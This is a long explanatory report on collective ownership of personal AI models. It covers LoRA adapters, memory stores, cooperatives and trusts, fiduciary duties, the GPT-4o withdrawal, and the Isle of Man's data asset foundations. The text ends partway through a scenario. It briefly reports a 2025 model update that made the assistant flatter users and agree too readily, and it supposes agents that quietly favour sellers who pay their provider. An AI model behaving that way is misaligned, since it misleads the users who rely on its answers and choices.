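# Collective ownership of personal AI models and the control it gives individuals

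## What a personal AI model consists of and how a group can hold one

A personal AI model is an AI system adapted to one person. It might draft letters in that person's style or keep track of their circumstances between conversations. Usually a company supplies and runs the system, and the person has an account with that company. Collective ownership is a proposed alternative in which a trust, cooperative or similar body would hold the models, or the data behind them, for the people concerned. Its proponents hope that a group can insist on terms that a single customer cannot.

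How much a group could insist on depends on what it holds. A personal model is made up of parts that rarely all have the same owner.

### The parts and who controls them

Most of the system is the base model, a large general model that a company or public institute has trained on text from many people. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model and train it further. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights under a licence, while developers of closed models keep them on their own servers and sell access to the model.

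The personal part is added to a base model. It may be an adapter (a small set of extra weights trained on one person's examples), a memory store of saved facts and past conversations that the system consults when it answers that person, or just standing instructions in ordinary prose, such as "answer in Welsh, and briefly". Some systems combine all three. A computer also has to do the inference, which means running the trained model to produce an answer. A small model can run on the user's phone, but a large one needs a data centre, whose operator can switch the model off.

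Users have more control over their instructions than over any other part of a personal AI model, because they write the text and can paste it into another system. But a company may still own the system that stores the text. OpenAI, for example, set November 30, 2026 as the shutdown date for the reusable prompts that developers stored on its platform, and advised them to move the text into their own code.

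Users have less control over a chatbot's memory than it appears. Around February 2026, OpenAI's help page told users of its chatbot, "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers". *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) searched users' conversations for wording that asked the system to remember something, and found no such request behind 96 percent of the memory entries. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) similarly found that the system extracted 95.36 percent of 7,051 memory updates without a command from the user. These figures probably understate users' influence a little, because their choice of topics affects what the system saves, but that is a weak form of control.

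### Why owning an adapter is not owning a model

The adapter seems the most promising thing for a group to own, because it is a file made from one person's data that changes how the model behaves. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the usual design, a Microsoft method called low-rank adaptation.

A language model contains many large grids of weights, or matrices. Take one with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes about 16.8 million weights. Hu and colleagues freeze this matrix, W₀, and train two thin ones beside it: B, with 4,096 rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and 4,096 columns. Multiplying B by A gives a matrix of the full size again. The number r is the adapter's rank, and a higher rank allows more complicated changes. At rank 16 each thin matrix has 65,536 weights, so the adapter for this matrix has 131,072, or 0.8 percent of the original. For an input x, the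 layer now computes

h = W₀x + BAx

The first term is what the base model would produce on its own, and the second is a correction to it. Training starts with B set to zero, so the correction is initially zero.

Without W₀, there is nothing to correct. Another matrix of the same size could not replace it, because x comes from the earlier layers of the same base model, and training fitted the correction to those inputs.

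For GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues reduced the adapter to 35 megabytes, but using it still requires the 350-gigabyte base model. They calculated that storing 100 adapted models takes about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for 100 full copies. A group that has the base model can therefore serve a hundred members with roughly the storage needed for one. If the group has only the hundred adapters, which total 3.5 gigabytes, it depends on someone else's base model to use them.

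The owner of the base can also replace it. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measured what this does to personal adapters on phones, using a task where the model learns how each of 19 people tags films. The adapter for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, has 17.4 million weights, against 1.7 billion in the base. The next generation of Qwen has fewer layers, a different kind of attention in three quarters of them, and a vocabulary of about 248,000 word-pieces, up from 152,000, so the old adapter does not load. Starting again with the vendor's generic adapter lowered accuracy by 15.4 percentage points on one upgrade and 12.1 on another. Even when the new base had the same architecture and only its weights had changed, the copied adapter lost 7.2 points and got 23 percent of the previously correct answers wrong. *ReLoRA* (2026) also found that old adapters did worse on updated versions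 of a Llama model than on the original. According to *Heirloom*, Apple changed the base model on its devices at least three times between mid-2025 and June 2026.

There are ways to keep the personal part when the base model changes. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) proposes translating an adapter mathematically from one base to another without any training data. Chen and colleagues tried a different published mapping on one of their upgrades, but it performed poorly. They instead ran the old personal model over the films in the user's history, recorded its answers, and trained a new adapter to imitate them. The result came within 1.7 points of retraining on the user's own labels. For a four-billion-weight model, the process took 38 minutes and a fifth of the battery on one phone. The study covered only 19 people and a narrow task, tagging films, but the method suggests that a careful holder should keep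 the adapter, the person's past inputs, and the ability to run the old base long enough to copy from it.

With a closed model, the company controls that last item. At OpenAI, a customer's fine-tuned model (an existing model given further training on the customer's own examples) shuts down when its base does. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will shut down on January 14, 2027, along with customers' fine-tuned versions of them. From January 6, even existing customers cannot start new fine-tuning jobs on the self-serve platform. Apple let app developers train adapters of about 160 megabytes for its on-device model, one for each version of the base. In *Foundation Models adapter training*, Apple warns developers that the last release of the toolkit does not work with version 27 of its operating systems. Developers still have their adapter files and the rights to them, but when one asked for an update in the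 forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*, the answer was "we're no longer supporting adapters as of OS 27".

If the base model has open weights, a group could hold complete personal models for its members, within the terms of the base model's licence. *Tutorial 502* from Thinking Machines, an AI company that sells a fine-tuning service, shows customers how to export an adapter measured in megabytes and attach it to a base model measured in gigabytes, which they load themselves. Thinking Machines also documents how to merge the two by permanently adding the adapter's correction to the base weights, which produces a complete model with no separate adapter. The group would also need to find computers to run the models.

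### Forms a holder can take

The holder is the body that has legal title to the model or data, or contractual power over it. It can take several legal forms, which differ most in who decides, who benefits and what duty the people in charge owe. The strongest such duty is a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act loyally and carefully in another person's interest.

| Holder | Who decides | Who benefits | Duty owed |
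|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Trustees, within the terms of the trust deed | The beneficiaries | Fiduciary duty to the beneficiaries, enforceable in court |
| Cooperative | Members, normally with one vote each, and the board they elect | The members | The board's duties of care and loyalty, and of obedience to the law |
| Foundation | A board, under the founding charter | The people or purpose in the charter | Duty to carry out the charter |
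| DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation) | Token holders, usually in proportion to their tokens | Usually the token holders | Whatever rules the software enforces; legal duties are often unsettled |
| Company under contract | The company's management | Its owners, and customers as far as the contract goes | To do what the contract promises |

A beneficiary of a trust may have strong protection but no vote. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Exploring legal mechanisms for data stewardship* (2021), written with the UK's AI Council, allows for data trusts that consult their beneficiaries constantly and for others that leave every decision to the trustee. Mendonça, Di Marzo and Abdennadher (2025) write in *Data Cooperatives* that beneficiaries give up some control in return for legal protection. In a trust, they explain, the trustees legally own the data, whereas a cooperative looks after data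 that its members still own. Delacroix and Lawrence proposed data trusts in 2019 as a way to exercise rights over data, and whether a trust can own a model is a harder legal question than whether it can exercise those rights.

Members of a cooperative can vote, but they can also be outvoted. Fink (2024), in *Data cooperative*, describes the board's duty of loyalty as first allegiance to the cooperative, so the board may refuse a member who wants something unusual from a personal model and do nothing wrong. In a DAO, a few large token holders can outvote everyone else. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, lists that kind of capture among the failings of DAOs, along with low participation and the use of code where someone should exercise accountable judgment.

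An organisation's name does not reliably show its legal form. The term "data trust" began in a 2017 report to the British government as a loose name for any trustworthy way of managing data, and only later acquired its strict sense in trust law. Fink found that some organisations calling themselves data cooperatives are not legally cooperatives, and that there are few genuine ones. In 2021 the Ada Lovelace Institute considered cooperatives to be already in use, while data trusts still needed piloting.

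### The credit-union proposal

Much of the thinking about cooperatives in this field goes back to Hardjono and Pentland (2019). *Data Cooperatives* compared the concentration of personal data in a few companies with the concentration of industry and banking a century earlier, which people had answered by forming trade unions and cooperative banks. It proposed that credit unions, which are not-for-profit financial institutions owned by their members, could play a similar role for personal data. Almost 100 million Americans belonged to one. Credit unions already held members' digital records under a legal charter, and nearly all of them used common software through regional associations, so Hardjono and Pentland thought the idea could spread quickly.

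In their design, each member legally owns copies of their own data and keeps them in a personal data store, at the cooperative or elsewhere. The member can add or remove data and can suspend access. The cooperative owes its first duty to the members and runs under bylaws they have all agreed to. Selling data is not the aim. In one example, ride-share drivers could pool their records to find out whether they earn the same as others on similar routes, which no driver can discover alone. The cooperative could then use the findings to negotiate.

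An outsider who wants to query members' data submits an algorithm to the cooperative, which has it vetted for bias and privacy violations. The algorithm then runs inside the data stores. By default, it returns an aggregate coarse enough that nobody can pick out an individual. An answer about one person requires that person's informed consent. Because outsiders never receive a copy of the records, a member can cut off access by withdrawing consent.

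This rule is hard to apply to personal models for two reasons. First, a closed base model cannot run in a credit union's data store unless its developer is willing to send the weights, so the rule fits open-weight models and models already on the member's phone. Second, an adapter is very different from an aggregate answer. Chen and colleagues point out that a personal adapter retains information from the user's choices, and that attackers can sometimes work out whether a given record was in its training data. A cooperative that followed the 2019 rule would have to treat the adapter as personal data and keep it in the store too.

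Later versions put more weight on bargaining. In Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), the political economist Divya Siddarth proposed cooperatives that would negotiate with companies over who may view, store, use or buy members' data. Siddarth argued for negotiating collectively because most data has several authors. An email thread, for example, has a sender, a recipient and anyone copied in. A memory store built from someone's correspondence also has several authors, whereas a bank balance belongs to one account. "My data" is therefore a less solid basis for ownership than the credit-union comparison implies.

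### What groups hold now, and what to ask about it

Few organisations hold the models of individuals. Most existing cases hold pooled data, a shared model that serves everyone alike, or access to models others made. Garrido-Merchán's survey of collectively governed AI describes ten recurring types, including data trusts, public computing centres and open-weight collaborations, and none of them holds personal models. Garrido-Merchán also argues that a group that pools only one layer of the technology remains exposed at the others. Data cooperatives, for instance, generally lack the computing power to use the data they collect. A group that holds an adapter without its base model has the same problem on a smaller scale.

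So evidence about collective control of personal models has to come mostly from related cases, and "ownership" is too imprecise a term for comparing them. The important thing to compare is leverage, the ability to change how a model behaves or is trained against the wishes of whoever runs or trains it. Five questions help assess this leverage.

1. Who has title? The answer may differ for the base, the adapter, the memory store and the data, and for some parts there may be only a contract.
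2. Who can change the model's behaviour? Editing instructions counts for something, but the owner of the base can alter behaviour underneath them.
3. Who decides on training? This covers which data go in, when retraining happens, and whether members' data may also train models for other people.
4. Who can stop the model? A member may be able to stop using it while the operator keeps it running, or may want to keep it when the operator shuts it down.
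5. What does a departing member take away? A usable model, a file that needs someone else's base, a copy of their data, or nothing.

The last of these may become harder to answer as the technology improves. In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) examined how much of a personal adapter is specific to its user. They looked for patterns in one set of users' adapters and tested them on other users' adapters. Thirty-two shared directions, 0.8 percent of those available, accounted for 54 to 68 percent of the changes, measured by their squared size. They then built a system that keeps nearly everything in a shared bank of components, selects among them using the person's history, and trains only eight numbers for each new user. This system outperformed private adapters with 4.19 million weights per user on all six tasks.

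Most of the value is in the bank, which was trained on many people's histories, and this is an argument for holding such systems collectively. But a departing member could take the eight numbers and their own history, and neither would personalise anything without the bank. Members whose histories helped to train the bank would also leave that contribution behind. A cooperative using this method would need a bylaw on whether departing members get a copy of the bank.

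## How much control customers have over a company's personal AI

Customers already have some control over the personal AI that companies sell them, and collective ownership is worth the trouble only if it gives them more.

The newest products are personal agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. OpenAI launched its dots agents on September 29, 2026, and opened them to subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan on December 2. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026), dots launched on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model, and each has its own cloud computer. Their main rival is Meta's Muse. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts.

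### What a customer can set, refuse and delete

Customers have fairly detailed control over what a dot does. Users give a dot its goals, connect the apps it may work in and write Custom Rules for it, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), a guide based on OpenAI's help pages, lists further controls. The user can make the dot ask before it opens each new website, and has to approve the use of a saved login, although the dot then stays signed in until the session expires. The user has to take over to change a password or transfer money. An activity list shows each step of a task, and the user can pause or delete the dot at any time.

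Customers have much less control over what the dot has learned about them. Xcelcor quotes OpenAI's statement that users "currently cannot view, delete, or directly modify individual dot memories". Dots also share memories with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Turning off ChatGPT's memory stops the sharing, but the dot keeps what it already has.

ChatGPT's own memory is easier to inspect. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a summary that users can read and correct, but removing something completely takes several steps. Someone who wants ChatGPT to forget their divorce has to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first mentioned it, because deleting one leaves the other in place. They also have to remove any file that mentions the divorce and disconnect any app, such as email, that contains it. The "Don't mention this again" option makes the subject come up less often but doesn't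 delete any of these sources. Because the summary can omit details, the user has no sure way to check that everything has been removed.

Customers can opt out of letting OpenAI train on their conversations, but on personal plans the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on by default. It also covers a dot's actions and data from connected apps, which can include other people's messages if one of the apps is an email account. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* lists exceptions to the opt-out. If customers rate an answer with a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. It may also use content from sessions in a special-access cybersecurity programme, and its coding tool has a separate setting. Customers can choose whether to contribute their data, but they have no say in what the next model learns from it.

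Organisations get better terms than individual customers. By default, OpenAI does not train on content from its business, enterprise and education plans. This suggests that a group could improve its members' position by buying together, without owning anything. However, members of those workspaces generally have to ask the workspace owner to export their data or delete their accounts. A body that arranges its members' access to other companies' models, such as the Inference Cooperative, would need to make sure that members don't lose individual rights in exchange for collective ones.

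ChatGPT users can adjust its warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and use of emoji, but OpenAI can change the model that these settings adjust. OpenAI's *Model release notes* record that on January 22, 2026, the company made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company gives the model. Users could still pick another style, but OpenAI chose the baseline they would be adjusting. It also decides when to replace the model.

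### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In August 2025, many customers tried to reverse one of those decisions. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-5 on August 7, and customers lost access to GPT-4o, until then ChatGPT's main model, when they received GPT-5. The developer and blogger Simon Willison noted that there was "no deprecation period at all" and that existing GPT-4o chats would open in GPT-5. Developers who build software on OpenAI's models have better protection, since OpenAI promises to email them before it retires one.

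Users protested immediately. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o campaign and found some form of emotional attachment to the model in 27 percent of them. Other users had built their work around GPT-4o and had to rebuild it without warning. Many objected to losing the choice itself, including one who wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

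OpenAI gave way within a day or so, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers and that the company would "watch usage to determine how long to support it" (Willison, 2025). Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* quotes his explanation that the company had underestimated how much the things people liked in GPT-4o mattered to them. By August 12 every paying customer had GPT-4o in the model menu again, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

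OpenAI gave that notice on January 29, 2026, fifteen days before it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. Business, enterprise and education customers could still use the model inside their custom chatbots until April 3. OpenAI (2026) said that its newer models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, now had the warmth and creative ability that users had asked for, along with settings to adjust their tone, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That percentage is hard to interpret because OpenAI did not say which users it counted. If the total included people on the free plan, most of them could not have chosen GPT-4o anyway.

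The campaign had become fairly organised by then, but it did not save the model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted roughly 57,400 posts by theme and found that 11 percent were about collective action and 10 percent about users' rights and the governance of AI.

The customers had some influence. They got six more months of GPT-4o and, by OpenAI's account, helped shape its successors. But they had little leverage, since OpenAI could restore GPT-4o cheaply, did so only for paying customers, and kept the right to decide how long it would stay available.

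Owning the personal parts of the system would not have helped either. Customers still had their instructions and chat histories, which OpenAI moved to newer models automatically, but they wanted the base model. That model is closed, so a group could have kept it only with a copy of the weights or a contract requiring OpenAI to keep running it.

A company's power to withdraw a model can also protect its users. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model flatter people and agree with them too readily. Some users may have liked that version. A group that could veto withdrawals would need a way to handle cases where its members like a harmful model.

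### Moving a memory to another system

A customer who cannot keep a model may still want to move its memory to another service. People on ChatGPT's personal plans can request a copy of their data, including their chat history, and European law gives people rights to obtain and move their data. But a chat history is long, and the new system would have to work out what matters in it. It is quicker to ask the old chatbot what it remembers and copy the answer. In early 2026 Anthropic supplied a prompt for this, so that people moving to its Claude chatbot could paste in the reply. This method captures only what the old chatbot lists, which may leave out a good deal.

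Common formats would make this more reliable. The Data Transfer Initiative, a non-profit that Apple, Google and Meta support, develops tools for moving data directly between services. In 2024 the AI company Inflection began working with it so that users of the Pi chatbot could take their conversations elsewhere. In 2025 Anand Shah, Tobin South and colleagues proposed the Human Context Protocol, a more ambitious arrangement in which people would keep a record of their preferences outside any one company and decide which AI systems could read which parts of it.

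The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in 2024, lets a chatbot consult outside databases and tools, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT* help pages explain how to connect a custom MCP server. A person could therefore already keep a memory store on their own server, or a cooperative could run one for its members, and connect it to whichever model they preferred. They would also need to turn off the company's own memory to stop it from building up a second record. The company would still decide how its model used the information, and could stop supporting the connection.

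Even a perfect export carries only information about the user, not the way the old model responded to it. A note that someone "prefers short answers" might produce two sentences from one model and two paragraphs from another. OpenAI's customers face the same problem when the company changes models. OpenAI's *What to expect when models change* says that their background and preferences can carry over to a new model, while "tone or style may change". An export also leaves out the software that selects relevant memories for each question, and anything the company has trained into weights. For an agent, the user would have to set up the permissions and logins again.

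### A legal duty of loyalty

Customers would need less bargaining power if the law required the company to act in their interest. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, made the best-known proposal of this kind in 2016. Doctors and lawyers owe their clients fiduciary duties because clients must reveal sensitive information, cannot easily check how the professional uses it, and depend on the professional's skill. Balkin argued that people are in a similar position with online companies, which invite their trust and know far more about them than they know about the companies. He proposed treating these companies as "information fiduciaries", with duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. The duties would be narrower than a doctor's. A company could still make money from personal data, but it could not win people's trust and then use their data against them.

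Balkin's argument seems to fit personal agents even better than the social networks and search engines he had in mind. A dot reads its user's email, signs in to their accounts and acts on their behalf. This is close to what a human agent does, and human agents already owe a duty of loyalty under agency law.

Lina Khan and David Pozen, then both at Columbia Law School, published the main critique in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2019. Their first objection was that directors would have divided loyalties. Under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors owe fiduciary duties to the corporation and its shareholders. Facebook earned its money by holding users' attention and selling advertisers access to them. A strong duty to users would have harmed that business and so conflicted with the directors' existing duties, while a duty weak enough to avoid the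 conflict would have changed little. Doctors may also be tempted to act against patients' interests, for example by ordering an unnecessary test, but their whole income does not depend on doing so. Khan and Pozen also feared that the proposal would distract lawmakers from reducing the companies' power directly, for example through competition law.

Balkin replied in 2020 that directors' duties to shareholders have never allowed a company to break the law for profit. Directors have to pursue profit within employment and environmental law, and a duty to users would be one more such limit. Andrew Tuch, a corporate law scholar, defended the proposal on similar grounds in 2021. Their argument is a good answer to the claim that the two duties are legally incompatible. Investment firms with shareholders of their own already manage clients' money under fiduciary duties.

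Incentives are a harder problem, because a company that profits from disloyalty to its customers will interpret its duty to them as narrowly as the courts allow. Subscriptions reduce this conflict but do not remove it. ChatGPT carries advertisements in some places, and OpenAI offers separate controls over how it personalises them. An agent that shops for its user could also favour sellers who pay the agent's provider. OpenAI's for-profit arm has been a public benefit corporation since 2025, so its directors must weigh the interests of people the company affects alongside those of shareholders. Under Delaware law, however, only shareholders, not customers, can sue to enforce this requirement.

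Loyal Agents is a project of Stanford University and Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products. It is trying to work out what loyalty would require of AI agents in practice, and combines legal research with technical work on how to build agents that put the consumer first and how to evaluate them. Evaluation matters because a duty is hard to enforce when nobody can detect a breach. For example, a customer booking one flight would never notice that an agent favours airlines that pay its provider a commission, but a tester could ask the agent to book the cheapest suitable flight many times and check for that pattern.

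A duty of loyalty probably wouldn't have helped GPT-4o's users much. It might have required longer notice in August 2025, but a court would be unlikely to order a company to run an old model indefinitely when the company could argue that the replacement served most customers better. The duty limits how a provider may treat its customers, but the provider still decides what to build, what to train it on and when to retire it. Customers who want a say in those decisions need either a contract that grants it or their own model.

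## Whether a trust or foundation can own a model: English trust law and the Isle of Man's 2026 statute

A contract normally binds only the people who make it. If a company promises a customer that it won't retrain her personal model and then sells the model, the buyer isn't normally bound by that promise. If the company becomes insolvent, her claim ranks with those of its other unsecured creditors. Property law can deal with both problems, which is the best legal reason for having a holder own the model.

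In English law, a trust is the usual way to own something on other people's behalf. The trustee's own creditors cannot take the trust property, and a buyer who knows that the sale breaks the terms of the trust takes the property subject to the beneficiaries' claims. A trust would therefore suit a personal model well, if a trustee can own a model.

### What a trust needs

Judges look for what lawyers have called the three certainties since *Knight v Knight* (1840). Whoever sets up the trust must intend to put the trustee under a legal duty. The property must be identifiable, and the beneficiaries must be identifiable so that someone can go to court if the trustee misbehaves.

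A group that signs a proper trust deed and keeps a list of its members can easily show that it intended to create a trust and who the beneficiaries are. Schemes for the general public are riskier. In the 1980s the High Court rejected a trust for the inhabitants of West Yorkshire because a class of about 2.5 million people was unworkable. A trust for everyone whose messages appear in a model's training data could fail for the same reason.

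The property is the hard part of putting a dataset in trust. Unlike a painting, a dataset can be handed over as a copy, so the person who hands it over still has the data, as does anyone who received a copy earlier. A trustee can guard one copy without having any control over the others.

English courts have also been reluctant to treat information as property. In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), a student got hold of an exam paper in advance, read it and meant to give it back. The court held that he had not stolen the information, because it was not property that could be stolen. In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), a firm that managed a publisher's subscriber database refused to hand it over until the publisher paid its bill. The Court of Appeal decided that the firm could not keep the database the way a garage can keep a car until the repairs are paid for, because nobody can have physical possession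 of something intangible.

### Putting rights in trust instead of data

Sylvie Delacroix, a legal scholar, and Neil Lawrence, a computer scientist, proposed a way round this in 2019. A trust can consist of rights, such as shares or a debt. People already have legal rights over data about them, such as the right to a copy and, in some cases, the right to have it erased, but one person gains little by using them alone. Under the proposal, many people would place these rights in a trust, and a trustee with a fiduciary duty would exercise them together. People could choose among many trusts with different aims and switch later.

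The trust lawyers Lau, Penner and Wong (2020) were wary of the data trust, calling it "a very rough beast indeed" and attributing its popularity to a fascination with data rather than renewed interest in trusts.

People may not be able to give these rights away. A right to erasure belongs to the person whom the data describes. That person can authorise someone else to exercise it, but if they can withdraw the authority whenever they like, the supposed trustee is probably an agent. An agent also owes fiduciary duties, so members lose little in a dispute with the agent, but they lose the protection against buyers and creditors that made a trust attractive.

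The scheme also gives less control over models than over data. A trustee who can demand that a company copy or delete a member's records has bargaining power with that company. But those rights don't let the trustee decide what the next adapter should learn, or require anyone to keep an old base model running.

Keith Porcaro, an American legal scholar, has argued for also using trust law to reclaim things that someone derives from misused data. In an ordinary trust, if a trustee wrongly sells the trust's shares and buys a house with the money, the beneficiaries can claim the house. By analogy, if a trustee uses members' data to train a model for a private venture, the members might claim the model.

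English law gives some support for this even if information is not property. In *Boardman v Phipps* (1966), a family trust's solicitor used information he had obtained while acting for the trust to invest profitably in a company. He had acted honestly and the trust also made money, but the House of Lords made him give up his profit because he had gained it through his fiduciary position. Members could make a similar argument against a holder who owed them a fiduciary duty.

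The argument works much better for adapters than for base models. If a trustee trains an adapter entirely on one member's letters, the source of the data is fairly clear. If the same letters make up a millionth of a base model's training data, a court would have no sensible way to hand over the member's share of the weights. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission used a blunter remedy when it required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete the facial recognition models it had built from users' photos. Deletion deprives the company of its gain but doesn't give users a model they can run.

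### What there is to own in a set of weights

Weights raise the same problem as other data, with the extra complication that no person writes them. A trustee can own the hard drive that stores an adapter, because a drive is a physical object, but owning it gives the trustee no rights over a copy on someone else's drive.

Copyright would solve this if it applied, since it is property that a trustee can hold. But copyright normally protects an author's intellectual creation, and an adapter's weights are calculated automatically. UK law gives copyright in some computer-generated works to the person who made the arrangements for producing them, although in 2024 the government consulted on abolishing that rule. It is unsettled whether the rule covers weights. Even if it does, that person is probably the firm that ran the training, so the group would need the firm to sign the copyright over.

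Members have a stronger legal claim to their training examples. Someone who writes a letter usually owns the copyright in it and can transfer it to a trustee. Training normally involves copying the examples, so a trustee who holds the copyright can argue that retraining on them without permission infringes it. This argument doesn't cover the replies, because their copyright belongs to the correspondents.

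If the holder keeps an adapter confidential, a court can also stop someone who knows it is confidential from using or passing on a leaked copy. This protection ends once the file becomes public, and it does not cover an open-weight base model. A trustee can also hold the benefit of a contract, such as a data centre's promise to run the adapter and not alter it.

A trust for a personal model is therefore possible, but the trust property would be a drive, some copyrights and several contracts. A competent solicitor could draft this untidy arrangement, but a clear right in the weights themselves would be simpler.

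The *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, which became law on December 2, 2025, might eventually allow a model to be held in trust. English law traditionally divided personal property into things in possession, which are physical objects, and things in action, which are rights enforceable only by suing, such as debts. Some judges had doubted whether a bitcoin could be property because it is neither. The Act's single operative section removes that objection by providing that a thing can be property even if it falls outside both categories. The Act applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland.

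The Act removes an objection to treating weights as property, but it does not make them property. The Law Commission, the independent body whose recommendations led to the Act, says in *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent* that the courts will have to work out the boundaries of the third category and the rights that go with it. In its 2023 report, the Commission strongly emphasised whether a thing is rivalrous, meaning that one person's use or control of it excludes another's. A bitcoin is rivalrous because someone who sends it to a friend no longer has it. The owner of an adapter can send the file to ten friends and all eleven can run it, so an adapter is not rivalrous.

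Issuing a blockchain token for each adapter would not fix this. The token could well be property, because only one person can control it at a time, but anyone with the file could still run the adapter without the token.

### The Isle of Man's data asset foundations

The Isle of Man, a self-governing Crown Dependency between Britain and Ireland, has passed a law under which registering a dataset creates a property right in it. The law received Royal Assent in May 2026 and, according to Isle of Man Today, is the first statutory framework of its kind in the world.

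The right belongs to a data asset foundation. A foundation is a legal person, like a company, but it has no shareholders, and its board is called the council. *Eyes on Data*, an article promoting the scheme, says the island chose this over more familiar forms because data trusts lack legal personality and cooperatives are "democratic but inflexible for large-scale data operations". A group of individuals might well prefer a cooperative, because the people whose data a foundation holds have only the powers that its charter gives them.

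The scheme is meant mainly for organisations that already have valuable data. EDM Council (2026), a data-management association that helped develop the scheme, describes how a bank could separate a dataset from the rest of its business and then sell it, license it or rent it out.

#### How registration works

The Act provides the framework and leaves most of the working rules to regulations. *Data Asset Foundation Regime* (Strandskov, 2026), a white paper by the head of data strategy at the agency Digital Isle of Man, gives the fullest account of both. The government issued it for consultation in March, while the law was still a Bill, and it marks which parts were in the Bill and which were only proposals.

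Under the Bill, the data's owner signs a dedication instrument, which transfers specified rights in the data to the foundation. The foundation's council then applies for provisional registration under section 79. If the registrar accepts the application, the data appears on a public register, but nobody has a new property right yet. The foundation must next get an accredited outside assessor, called an assurance provider, to confirm that the asset meets the governance rules. The registrar can then fully register the asset under section 80. On full registration, section 80(4) vests a personal property right in the foundation, even if the asset is neither a thing in possession nor a thing in action.

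The foundation may use the asset only while the accreditation is valid. If the accreditation lapses, the foundation still owns the asset but cannot use it, and has 90 days to restore the accreditation. The registrar can extend this period once, by another 90 days. If the foundation misses the deadline, the registrar removes the asset from the register and the property right ends.

Data is still easy to copy after it is registered, but Strandskov argues that the law can create an exclusive right in something that isn't naturally exclusive, as it does with copyright and patents. The right covers a particular "registered instantiation" of the data, not the information in it, so two foundations that independently compiled equivalent datasets could both register them.

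The comparison with copyright is fair but limited, because copyright law lists the acts that only the owner may do, including copying. Strandskov says that the foundation can enforce claims to control access and license use, but it is less clear how far those claims reach against a stranger with a leaked copy, and the courts may have to decide. Strandskov also accepts that whether another country recognises the right will depend on that country's own law, which matters a good deal if the data centre is abroad, for example in Virginia.

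#### Progress since the Act

The register was not yet operating in June 2026, when the Department for Enterprise published its consultation response, *Data Asset Register and Data Asset Registrar White Paper Consultation* (2026). Only 12 people and organisations had replied through the website. Eight thought the framework was clear, proportionate and workable, or mostly so, three did not, and one was unsure. Several respondents worried that there were no assurance providers yet. A foundation cannot get a property right without one. The department answered that professional firms already had the necessary skills and only needed accreditation.

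The island's enterprise minister said in May that pilot activity was under way. The department's June response describes a pilot phase to test the design before full operation, with regulations, technical specifications and guidance still to come. The department then consulted on its *Proposed Fee Framework for the Data Asset Register* until August 13, before finalising the fee regulations.

Jersey, another Crown Dependency with a large trust industry, has been more conservative and has mostly adapted existing trust principles to data, according to Channel Eye's *Could governed data become the next offshore industry?* (2026). In the article's example, five banks want to pool their fraud records but don't trust one another, so an independent body decides who can use the records and for what. Jersey's approach has the advantage of familiar duties, but it does not create a new property right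 in data. Channel Eye doubts that legislation alone will create a market on either island, and suggests that a Jersey-style trust could one day operate inside a Manx foundation.

#### Whether a model could qualify

The Bill defines a data asset mainly by procedure, as data that someone has dedicated to a foundation under a dedication instrument and that the register lists as fully registered. An adapter is a file of numbers, so this definition doesn't obviously exclude it. But Strandskov's proposals on AI cover only models that train on registered data and models that generate data for registration. They do not provide for registering a model as an asset. A foundation would be allowed to register AI-generated data if it disclosed the kind of model, the human curation and any dependence on other training data. The foundation could argue that weights are a form of generated data, but the registrar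 could reasonably disagree.

The proposed categories would fit an adapter badly. Each asset would have one of four AI-use tiers, none of which is meant for running a model on behalf of one person. The strictest, AI-0, forbids any use in training or inference, so nobody could run an adapter registered at that tier. AI-1 allows internal analytics, AI-2 allows licensed training of outside models, and AI-3 makes the data available for general-purpose training.

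The register might also fail to show that an adapter has been retrained, which is the change a member would most want recorded. Because datasets change constantly, Strandskov proposes to record an asset's structure, sources and methods, and to let its contents change within declared limits without notice to the registrar. Retraining an adapter at the same rank changes only the values in its matrices, not their number or shape, so it could pass as a routine update. If the retraining used a new source of data, the foundation would have to notify the registrar, but only within 28 days of the change.

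A better plan would be to register the training examples. At tier AI-2, the licence would have to specify the type of model, the training method and any restrictions on outputs, so a foundation could hold a member's letters and license them for training one adapter for one purpose. This could be expensive, however. Strandskov suggests a cheaper, self-certified route for low-value assets, but only for non-personal data, so a member's letters would need full accreditation.

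### One adapter under a contract, a trust and a foundation

Suppose Carys has an adapter trained on ten years of her letters. She has told the holder not to mix in anyone else's writing. To save money, the holder retrains every member's adapter on everyone's letters together.

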